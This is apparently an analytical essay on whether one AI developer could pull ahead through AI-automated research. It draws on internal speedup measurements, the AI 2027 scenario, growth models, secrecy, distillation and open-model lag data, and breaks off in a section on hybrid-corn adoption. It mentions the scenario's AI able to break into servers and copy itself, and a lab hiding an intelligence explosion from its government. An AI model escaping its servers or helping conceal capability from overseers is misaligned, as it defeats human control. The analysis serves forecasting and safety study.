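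Cunningham and colleagues count this among the best evidence for an acceleration, but Anthropic chose moments when the human had made a poor choice. In 127 other moments, when the human's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The results are still useful for comparing models, because all of them faced the same cases, but they are much weaker evidence that Claude has better research judgement than the staff.

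### Why more code need not mean more research

The best-known figures are about code. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure covers lines that go into production, while the 90 percent or more given by Anthropic's leaders also includes scripts and experimental code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

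One reason is that writing code is only part of a researcher's job. If it took half of the researcher's time and became eight times faster, the researcher would finish the same projects about 1.8 times as fast, because deciding what to test, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results would take as long as before.

People also write more code when it takes less effort, and some of it would not have been worth writing before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cites this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so counting it as four years of labour saved would be wrong.

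At Anthropic, human review has become a new bottleneck because people can't check code changes as fast as Claude produces them. OpenAI similarly warns that the tasks AI does worst will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. It reports that experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown, and more experiments do not necessarily bring more discoveries.

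Tests with a measurable goal avoid some of these problems. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup for real training. Cunningham and colleagues add that autonomous work on such optimisation may soon bring diminishing returns, once the models have found the easy gains.

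In a more open-ended test, two human researchers and a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The human researchers closed about 23 percent in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

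Together, these tests strongly support part of the automation premise, that AI systems can do research when someone else has chosen the problem and a computer can score the answers. Their performance is uneven even within engineering. Companies report that their models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but do poorly on complex debugging.

### Whether AI progress itself has sped up

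If automated research is making a large difference, new models should improve faster. Naam saw no sign of this in September 2026, and Anthropic reported at about the same time that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

When Mythos Preview appeared in the spring, it had seemed to show that AI progress was accelerating. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warned that this was one data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that Anthropic measures its models on an internal version of the capabilities index and may optimise more heavily for its benchmarks, so its scores could be higher than Epoch AI's.

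In a later report on Anthropic, which Noahpinion quotes, METR researchers with access to private data concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in late 2025. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. This is better evidence than a poll of staff, but the report relies on Anthropic's own index, and outsiders can't check the data.

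Reports from November 2026 go further, though they are second-hand. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, the journalist Leighton Woodhouse writes that Anthropic acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. He treats this as evidence that the company has largely met its own definition of RSI. In a post titled *2027*, the personal blog therandomarchivist reports that OpenAI rated a new version of Astra "High" for its ability to improve AI. The post also quotes the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Only the claim about a doubled pace bears on the calibration, because the risk rating and Brin's remark do not measure speed.

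Even a confirmed doubling would not show that the loop sustains itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself would eventually make AI progress twice as fast as growth in staff and chips alone would, and progress would stay that fast only while staff and chips kept growing. A loop above the threshold might also double the pace, but progress would then keep accelerating even if staff and chips stopped growing.

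Labs are still adding people and chips, so the two cases could look alike for some time. The growing inputs also make past trends hard to interpret, even if a company records them carefully. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises productivity. A lab could give a new model to some teams a few weeks before the others and compare their research progress. It would need a better measure of progress than lines of code.

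## AI 2027 and the premise that one company can keep its advances secret

Anthropic and OpenAI have measured how much AI speeds up their own research, but a company can speed up without getting further ahead if its rivals soon learn whatever it learns. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, describes a company that does get further ahead. It lays out, month by month, what that company would have to hide and from whom. The group has since revised several of the scenario's assumptions.

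### OpenBrain's private speed-up

The company in AI 2027 is OpenBrain, a fictional American developer whose rivals start three to nine months behind. In late 2025 it decides to concentrate on AI that is good at AI research. The scenario expresses the resulting speedup as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with AI as it would have made in a week and a half without it, including the time it takes to run experiments.

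| Date in the scenario | Best internal system | Multiplier | Best OpenBrain models on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Agent-0, then Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Agent-3-mini |

AI 2027 attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms, and the multiplier applies only to that half. OpenBrain's compute keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress about five times faster.

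OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself partly because it could break into servers and copy itself, and partly because the company would rather use it for research than sell it. Customers get older or smaller models. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 only after competitors' public models have caught up with Agent-0. It releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027, when trailing American companies are selling systems almost as good as what OpenBrain had in January. Agent-3-mini costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-3 and is still far better than anything those companies offer.

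This secrecy is far from complete. Chinese spies have collected OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years, and many of those secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. In February 2027 China also steals the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained network, taking them in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. By August the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind OpenBrain, down from six months a year earlier. Its multiplier is 10, against OpenBrain's 25, mainly because it has half as much compute.

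OpenBrain's lead has shrunk in calendar time but grown in the amount of research it represents. A six-month lead at a multiplier of 1.5 equals nine months of work at the human pace, while a two-month lead at a multiplier between 10 and 25 equals roughly two to four years.

The scenario gives much less explanation of why the other American companies stay behind. Together they have about half of the world's AI compute, and their employees socialise and share houses with OpenBrain's, yet in July 2027 they are still about six months behind. By August the White House also has a plan to seize their data centres for OpenBrain if America's lead is in danger, so OpenBrain's position depends on political favour as well as secrecy.

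### What the authors have revised

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the co-author Eli Lifland explained why the scenario has a single leader. When the team began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, mostly because it had a head start in using much more compute than other companies. The race looked closer by the time of publication, but updating the scenario would have meant reworking the whole story. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team could have predicted one if it had realised that compute would not be concentrated in one company.

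A close race would also make it harder to withhold models. In the scenario, OpenBrain's internal systems are often at least a few months ahead of anything the public can see, and Lifland expects that gap to be smaller when the race is close. A company that keeps its best model off the market may lose customers if a rival is only a few weeks behind, which is less of a risk when it has a comfortable lead.

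The forecasts behind the scenario also relied on a mistaken assumption that if AI makes researchers twice as fast, software progress doubles. "Twice as fast" compares them with the same researchers working on the same problems without AI, and by the time such an AI exists, the remaining problems are harder. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because it predicts smaller speed-ups before then.

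In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. AI's speed-up of research was further behind than most other measures, partly because the team now thinks it overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. The updated model also includes the time needed to train each new system, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

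In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in nine months. Lifland told AXRP that his own median is about two years, counting from a slightly easier coding milestone, and that he sees about a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten years. A takeoff that slow would give rivals much more time to catch up.

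### Whether a company can own its algorithms

In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses research labour to develop better algorithms, keeps them secret, and uses them to do more research. One objection is that labour isn't the scarce input. AI companies put more effort into acquiring chips than into hiring. According to this objection, if extra researchers could start a self-sustaining loop, a company should be hiring them at almost any price.

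Human hiring is a poor test, because there are few excellent researchers and it takes years to train more, whereas a company can copy an AI researcher as many times as its chips allow. The scenario also assumes fairly modest gains from extra labour. In March 2027, Agent-3 gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 50,000 top coders working at 30 times human speed. That equals 1.5 million coders at normal speed, or 500 times the roughly 3,000 employees the company had a year earlier, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. In the growth law, a fourfold gain from 500 times the labour implies a λ of about 0.2, far below the 1.40 behind the 17-month estimate.

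In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander answers the compute objection differently, arguing that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently and that algorithms account for about half of AI scaling since 2020. The historical figure is weak support, because compute was growing throughout that period. His point about smarter researchers is stronger. Lifland recalls that in the newer model, unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times faster, because there would not be enough experiments. Better judgement about which experiments to run, which he calls research taste, makes each experiment more valuable.

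The objection that algorithms come from the whole field is harder to answer. Suppose OpenBrain makes a tenth of the discoveries it uses and gets the rest from other people's published work. If AI makes OpenBrain's researchers ten times as productive and everyone else's output stays the same, OpenBrain's progress becomes only 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times as fast. To progress ten times as fast, OpenBrain would have to increase its own output 91-fold.

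An automated workforce might manage that, so the objection weakens the early part of the story most. On the same assumption, a multiplier of 1.5 requires six times the output, and a multiplier of 3 requires 21 times. In 2026, Anthropic's research staff reported a fourfold gain, which was probably an overestimate. A company that made half of its own discoveries would need much smaller gains, but it would have to do as much useful research as all the others combined.

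### Two firms four months apart

Suppose a leader keeps every advance secret for exactly four months and a follower then copies it, so the follower is always four months behind. The table shows the leader's software quality as a multiple of the follower's, using the growth law with a first doubling of 4.5 months. The first results column uses the exponents from the 17-month calculation, so λ−β is 0.39.

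| Month | λ−β = 0.39 | λ−β = 0 | λ−β = −0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 17 | 17 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

When λ−β is 0.39, the gap grows from less than twofold to 17-fold, although the follower never falls further behind in time. The leader's software improves about 17-fold in the last four months, nearly as much as in the first thirteen. At seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each tripling of efficiency, the gap widens from about 4 points to 18, which is slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

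If returns are high enough, the leader therefore pulls further ahead even when the follower copies its advances after a fixed delay. To keep the gap at 1.8-fold, the follower would have to cut its delay to about 16 days by month 17. If λ−β is −0.39, the proportional gap shrinks even if the delay stays the same.

Returns just above the threshold make little difference to the gap. If r is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, and β is the same, the gap grows only from 1.8-fold to 2.0-fold by month 17.

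A ceiling on progress would also limit how long a large gap lasts. AI Futures Project gives an example in which AI makes research 100 times faster, but the cost of training a given model halves only five to ten times before progress levels off. Eight halvings would make software 256 times better. In the first column, the leader would reach that level just before month 17, with a lead of about 14-fold. The follower would reach it four months later, so the leader would have only those months to turn its advantage into something more durable.

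### A lead in months and a lead in ideas

Six years before AI 2027 came out, its lead author defended a related claim in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019). He was answering people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread among many projects through trade and the theft of technology. They thought no project would get far enough ahead to dominate, because others would always be close behind and could form coalitions against it.

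Kokotajlo replied that even in a takeoff of this kind, technology might advance 10 to 100 times faster than it did during the Industrial Revolution. A lead of between four months and three years could then matter as much as a lead of about thirty years did in the past, which might be enough for one country to overpower another. A project could keep such a lead by hoarding its innovations, if leaks did not speed up as much as technology did.

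In a later review he withdrew a key part of the argument, because he had overlooked that a lead measured in time shortens automatically when the whole field speeds up. Suppose a leading lab is 100 ideas ahead in a field that produces about 100 ideas a year, so it is about a year ahead. The field then becomes ten times as productive, and each year both labs gain 900 public ideas, while the leader adds 100 private ones and the follower adds 50. After a year the leader is 150 ideas ahead, but the follower now gains 950 ideas a year, so the lead is only about two months.

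His revised estimate was that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. He allowed that dominance might depend on the lead in ideas, which would make the lead in years less important. But in this example the lead in ideas grows by only half, while the total stock of ideas grows far more.

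The two-firm table assumes instead that every advance stays private for four months, which is why the gap can explode. If most advances become public immediately, the same acceleration helps both firms and the follower's delay shrinks. A single-system explosion therefore requires both high returns and a leader that makes most of the progress itself and keeps it private.

### Returns measured in an open field

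Any estimate of those returns for one secretive company uses exponents from fields in which researchers read each other's work. This is the mismatch raised at the start, and the newer forecasting model from AI Futures Project has it too. In that model, a tenfold improvement in software produces M tenfold increases in research effort, mainly through better research taste. Each further tenfold improvement requires β tenfold increases in the accumulated stock of research. On fixed hardware, progress accelerates if M is greater than β.

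Lifland told AXRP that the team sets β by fitting the model to the history of AI since the 2010s. Labs published their main methods for much of that time. Surveys about research taste inside a company can inform M, but no leading lab has worked in isolation long enough for anyone to measure β for that lab alone.

In the two-firm example, if losing access to outside ideas raised a lab's β from 1.01 to 1.40, r would fall to 1 and the lab's lead would stop growing. Isolation would also slow the lab down at first. More automated researchers could make up for that slowdown, but they would not necessarily bring β back down.

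A leader doesn't have to isolate itself, though, because it can keep learning from its rivals while publishing nothing. Keeping secrets is also easier for one company than for many rivals with thousands of employees between them. This is a good answer early in a takeoff, when rivals are still discovering things the leader doesn't know.

The assumption that the leader can keep learning from its rivals becomes less convincing as its lead grows. By month 17 in the example, the follower is repeating work that the leader did four months earlier. The leader may pick up an idea that it missed, but it has to make nearly all further progress alone. If its rivals respond by keeping their own work secret, it will lose even those occasional ideas. The steepest part of the curve therefore depends on the returns of one company working alone, which nobody has measured.

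### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can also deprive a company of the money it needs for chips. In a simple model by the writer Ben Hoffman, an AI can spend its effort either earning money for hardware or improving its own software. Its ability is H^a × S^b, where H is hardware, which the project has to buy, and S is software, which the AI is best placed to design for itself.

A project should put a share b/(a+b) of its effort into software, whatever the price of hardware. If a and b are equal, the AI should spend half its time working for other people to pay for hardware. If both are one half, a project that does this grows exponentially, while one that only improves itself on its original hardware gains a constant amount of ability each year. A project can explode without trading only if b is above 1, so that software improvements speed up further improvement on fixed hardware.

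In Hoffman's model, a project can trade without revealing its software. It can sell its AI's work, buy chips with the proceeds and still end up far ahead. A single winner is unlikely if projects share or license their algorithms, because anyone with enough hardware could then build an equally good AI. A company can therefore sell services while keeping its methods secret, at least until the best service it can offer depends on releasing its best model.

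OpenBrain follows roughly this plan. In 2026 it earns $35 billion and spends $40 billion on compute, and in 2027 it sells a cheaper version of a system that it keeps for itself. This works because the cheaper version is better than any rival's best model. In the close race that Lifland now expects, a rival might offer something better, and OpenBrain would have to either release its most advanced system or lose income. Keeping that system private would also prevent OpenBrain from learning from customers' use of it.

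A company could raise money from investors instead of selling its technology. When critics of Kokotajlo's 2019 argument pointed out that projects which sold their technology would have more money for research, he replied that wealthy backers can fund a company for years. Hoffman's model also allows borrowing, so the project can put all its own effort into software and use the borrowed money for hardware. But lenders have to believe in progress that the project may not let them see.

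*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a company that hides the intelligence explosion itself. The company might fear that its government would nationalise it or shut it down, that a foreign state would steal the system, or that rivals would race harder if they knew. The essay's main guess for the cost is $10 billion to $100 billion, within a much wider range of possibilities. The company could raise part of the money by selling weaker models or giving quantitative finance firms limited access to better ones. If the explosion lasted only a few months, most of the data centres it used would already exist, and outsiders couldn't easily tell from their size what they were running.

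Automation would also reduce the number of people who had to know about the advances. A small team could direct thousands of AI researchers, which couldn't discuss their work outside the company, and the company could record everything the AIs did and erase their memories. The essay concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible. One commenter replied that competition would probably be intense and that slightly worse AI is often cheap and good enough, which would reduce the rewards of having the most advanced AI.

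Hiding an intelligence explosion is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping its gains. A company could announce its results while keeping its methods secret, or it could hide everything from the public and still lose its model to a spy. Replacing researchers with AI also creates a new danger, because the model that does the company's research is a file of a few terabytes. A thief who copies it gets the automated researchers along with the product, as China does in AI 2027 when it steals Agent-2. The thief still needs enough chips to run them.

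In its 2026 update, AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had probably not reached the level of security that AI 2027 gives OpenBrain by mid-2026. Their security may be better for model weights alone. OpenBrain's level should stop leading criminal hackers and disgruntled insiders, but even in the scenario it doesn't stop China.

A leader that keeps its software from being stolen might be able to use it to get more hardware. Lifland suggested on AXRP that a company with much better AI could buy chips from its rivals, because each chip would be worth more to the leader than to them. With a 17-fold lead in software, the leader could in principle get 17 times as much useful work from the same chip. He presented this as an intuition. Rivals that understood why the leader wanted their chips might refuse to sell at any price.

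### When the field amplifies itself and no company does

Whether AI companies share their advances can determine whether an intelligence explosion happens at all. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares how strongly an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. The ratio of the first to the second is a reproduction number that works like Yudkowsky's *k*. If it is above 1, the effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade.

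Burtsev then extends the model to several labs that learn from one another, each with its own reproduction number. The network can be above the threshold even if every lab is below it, because an improvement in one lab helps a second lab, whose work later helps the first. Burtsev doesn't estimate how strong these links are in practice, but an invented example shows how much they could matter.

Suppose each of three similar labs has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and an improvement in either of the other labs adds 0.4.

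| Arrangement | Reproduction number of the network |
|---|---|
| All three share | 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.5 |
| One lab keeps its work secret but learns from the other two, which still share | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 |
| No lab shares | 0.7 |

Improvements build on each other quickly when labs share everything, but fade in every lab when none of them share. Without sharing, a single-system explosion is impossible, however well the leader protects its secrets. Someone who saw the whole field accelerating might correctly conclude that returns were high enough for an explosion, but wrongly expect one inside a secretive company.

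The middle case is the most favourable to a free-rider. The secretive lab contributes nothing, but the other two share just enough with each other to keep the field above the threshold. Because the secretive lab receives improvements from both, its gains eventually become about twice as large as theirs. If there were only one other lab, the same secrecy would break the loop, because that lab would receive nothing and both labs would be at 0.7.

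The conflict disappears if a lab's own reproduction number rises above 1. Automation might do this by making each improvement more useful to the lab that made it, as long as progress doesn't get harder at the same rate. A company could then share with and learn from the field until it could sustain the loop alone, and then stop sharing. But if the labs had been sharing until then, its rivals would probably be close to the same point.

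## How long leading AI developers have kept their lead since 2023

An AI lab trying to pull far ahead of its rivals starts with whatever lead it already has. Since 2023, the leading lab's advantage has usually been small, at least judging by the models that companies have released.

### First place since GPT-4

Epoch AI used its capabilities index to work out which model led on each day since March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, including Claude 3 Opus. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

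Companies kept the lead for longer than individual models did, because they sometimes replaced their own leading model with a newer one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before the company's o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was in first place for more than six months before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it in March 2025. OpenAI regained the lead in April with o3 and kept it for another seven months, during which three more of its models took the lead in turn.

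A developer can be in first place with only a small lead. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it scored about three points more than xAI's Grok 4, which was a month old. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, three points is about two and a half months of progress.

Some leads are too narrow to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, even if it is within the margin of error, and old scores shift slightly as it adds new benchmarks. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch AI's later table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points.

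### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight* model, so these models show how quickly frontier abilities become available to everyone. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it.

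The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the recent rate. The four-month figure is lower because an open-weight model needs to beat the older model in only 5 percent of resamplings of the benchmark results to count as having caught up. The lag is six months if the open-weight model's central estimate has to be higher than the older model's.

Even six months may be too low an estimate of how far open-weight models lag, because they tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

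The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking skills of open-weight and frontier models. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks.

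AISI estimates the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. That range understates how far V4-Pro lags, since it did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was never at the frontier for hacking.

Later estimates use other tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index built from cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach frontier models' earlier scores.

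| Published in 2026 | What was compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Best open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Mid-year | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
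| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| December | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |

The measured lead depends heavily on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Barry's broader index, the same model was at least six months behind.

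It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. By their count, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the current era of AI agents. But GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests for this era, and open-weight models took six months to match it. The trend also rests on only three eras, each with its own set of benchmarks.

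Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, by contrast, gives an estimate that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall as much as nine months behind because of tighter chip controls and new defences against copying. It lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 points on a broad index where Claude Fable 5.2 has 65, yet Raschka puts the same Kimi model only 93 days behind. Both can be right, because Raschka measures the time since the best models were at Kimi's level, and they may have improved a lot since then.

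### How advances reach rivals

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Chinese developers probably kept up partly by learning from the leaders.

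The easiest way for a lab to learn from others is to read what they publish. This helps leaders as well as followers, and a rich lab may benefit more from a published method if it works best at large scale. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and talk to friends at other companies. They move both to and from the leading labs, but the leaders have an advantage in hiring because they pay more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

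A rival can also rediscover a method, which is much easier once someone has shown that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite having limited public information.

A developer can ask a rival's stronger model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, without knowing the rival's methods. This is often called *distillation*. About 4 billion tokens can pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of distillation.

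Distillation might reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but it has limits. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. A copy may also miss abilities that rarely appear in the original model's answers. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests distillation may be the reason.

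A company that distils a rival's model gets some of that model's abilities without learning how to build the next one. In ordinary competition, this keeps the follower behind. Not knowing how to build the next model would matter less if the copied ability were AI research, because the follower could use the copy to work on a successor.

Theft can transfer methods and whole models, as it does in AI 2027. Benchmark scores can't show how much theft has contributed to the record, because a stolen idea and a rediscovered one can produce the same score.

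### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was the first widely available reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, just over four months later.

OpenAI had said that it trained o1 by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of reasoning, and that the model did better with more training and more time to reason. But it kept the training recipe and the model's size secret, and showed users only a summary of the reasoning, which made distillation harder. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper describing its training, but not the training data.

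By September 2024, DeepSeek already had public clues and research to draw on. Cloutier and colleagues note that an OpenAI paper and a prominent hire had been early signs of work on reasoning, and that every major lab was publishing related research by mid-2024. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that training R1 also took about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

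DeepSeek reproduced the method behind o1-preview in about four months, but its model, R1, scored 12.1 points lower than o1-preview in Cloutier and colleagues' tests, on a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, more than eight months after o1-preview's release. By then OpenAI had released o3, which improved on o1-preview.

This is strong evidence that a company can't keep a major advance to itself once it has released a product based on it. It is weaker evidence about advances a company never releases, because outsiders couldn't test o1 or train on its answers until OpenAI made it available.

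### Private models and public dates

All these lags are measured from public releases, but the retention premise is about what labs have internally. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, so GPT-4 had existed for about 19 months when Claude 3 Opus came out. OpenAI's internal lead was those 19 months minus the time Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus before releasing it.

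Some of the strongest models of 2026 were also used privately before the public could use them. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview in March. Organisations in Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme, also had early access, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, which would be 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

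They use the comparison with GPT-4 to argue that long delays before release are nothing new. The delay has roughly halved, from 218 days to 114, but frontier models now improve faster. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for models before the reasoning era, 218 days corresponds to about 3.6 points of progress. At 14 points a year, 114 days corresponds to about 4.4. So the private period may cover slightly more progress than it did in 2023.

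Followers also delay the public release of their models. Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on research by the analyst firm RedMonk, describes a growing delay between the announcement of open-weight models and the release of their weights. Suppose a follower releases a model four months after the leader releases an equally good one. If the leader first used its model privately for 114 days and the follower did so for 30, the leader had its model almost seven months before the follower did. If both used their models privately for the same length of time, the leader was four months ahead.

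Withholding a model can also lengthen the lead. Rivals can't distil a model they can't access, and they may not know that its method works. Staff who change jobs could still pass on the secret, and rivals could steal it. Epoch AI's record comes from a market in which companies usually made money by releasing their best models, so it may underestimate how long a lab could keep an advance it used only for research.

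Nearly all of the record also comes from a time when people did most of the research. In April 2026, *Keeping up with the GPTs* described the gains from using AI to speed up AI research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. As those gains grow, labs with more chips could pull further ahead.

There is some evidence against a large private lead in 2026. In April, AISI saw two of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, one from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the other from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two companies are unlikely to reach such similar levels at the same time if one of them is far ahead in private, though one could have been holding back something better.

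Comparing unreleased models would give the most direct evidence of a widening private lead. Outside evaluators could record when each lab finished training a model, test it on private benchmarks, and measure how long the nearest rival's internal model took to match it. The lead is widening in time if that interval grows from one model to the next, and in capability if the interval stays the same while progress accelerates.

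Without such access, outsiders would have to look for a lab whose releases take its nearest rival longer and longer to match. The leader's gap over open-weight models is less useful, because another company with a large data centre could be only weeks behind. Evaluators would also need to know how much compute each lab used, because a lab could gain an equally large lead by buying more chips, which would not show that it had kept its ideas from spreading. A lab that needed less and less compute than its rivals to reach the same level would be better evidence of that.

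## Hybrid corn, electric motors and the mathematics of technology adoption

The leads that AI developers have held since 2023 have been in test scores. Such a lead produces output or power only when someone uses the better AI, and economists have studied since the 1950s how long people take to adopt new technologies. Their models, like models of self-improvement, include feedback and periods of very fast growth. But slow adoption in the past is evidence against only some of the premises of a takeoff.

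### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

Hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines, yields about 15 to 20 percent more than the varieties American farmers grew before. Donald Jones, at an experiment station in Connecticut, found a practical way to produce the seed in 1918, but few farmers could buy it until the 1930s. Iowa's farmers planted hybrids on 6 percent of their corn acreage in 1935 and 90 percent in 1940. Georgia's farmers had barely begun to switch by 1948.

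Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, reduced these histories to three numbers for each area by fitting a logistic curve:

P = K / (1 + e^(−(a+bt)))

P is the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids at time t, and K is the ceiling it approaches. The slope b sets the speed, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. The share grows at the rate bP(K−P)/K, so the curve is S-shaped, with slow growth when P is small, the fastest growth when P is half of K, and slow growth again as P nears K.

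Griliches fitted the curve to 31 states and 132 smaller districts. In the table, the start is the year an area reached 10 percent of its ceiling. The time from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling is about 4.4/b, where b is the slope.

| State | Start | Slope (b) | Years from 10 to 90 percent of ceiling | Ceiling (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
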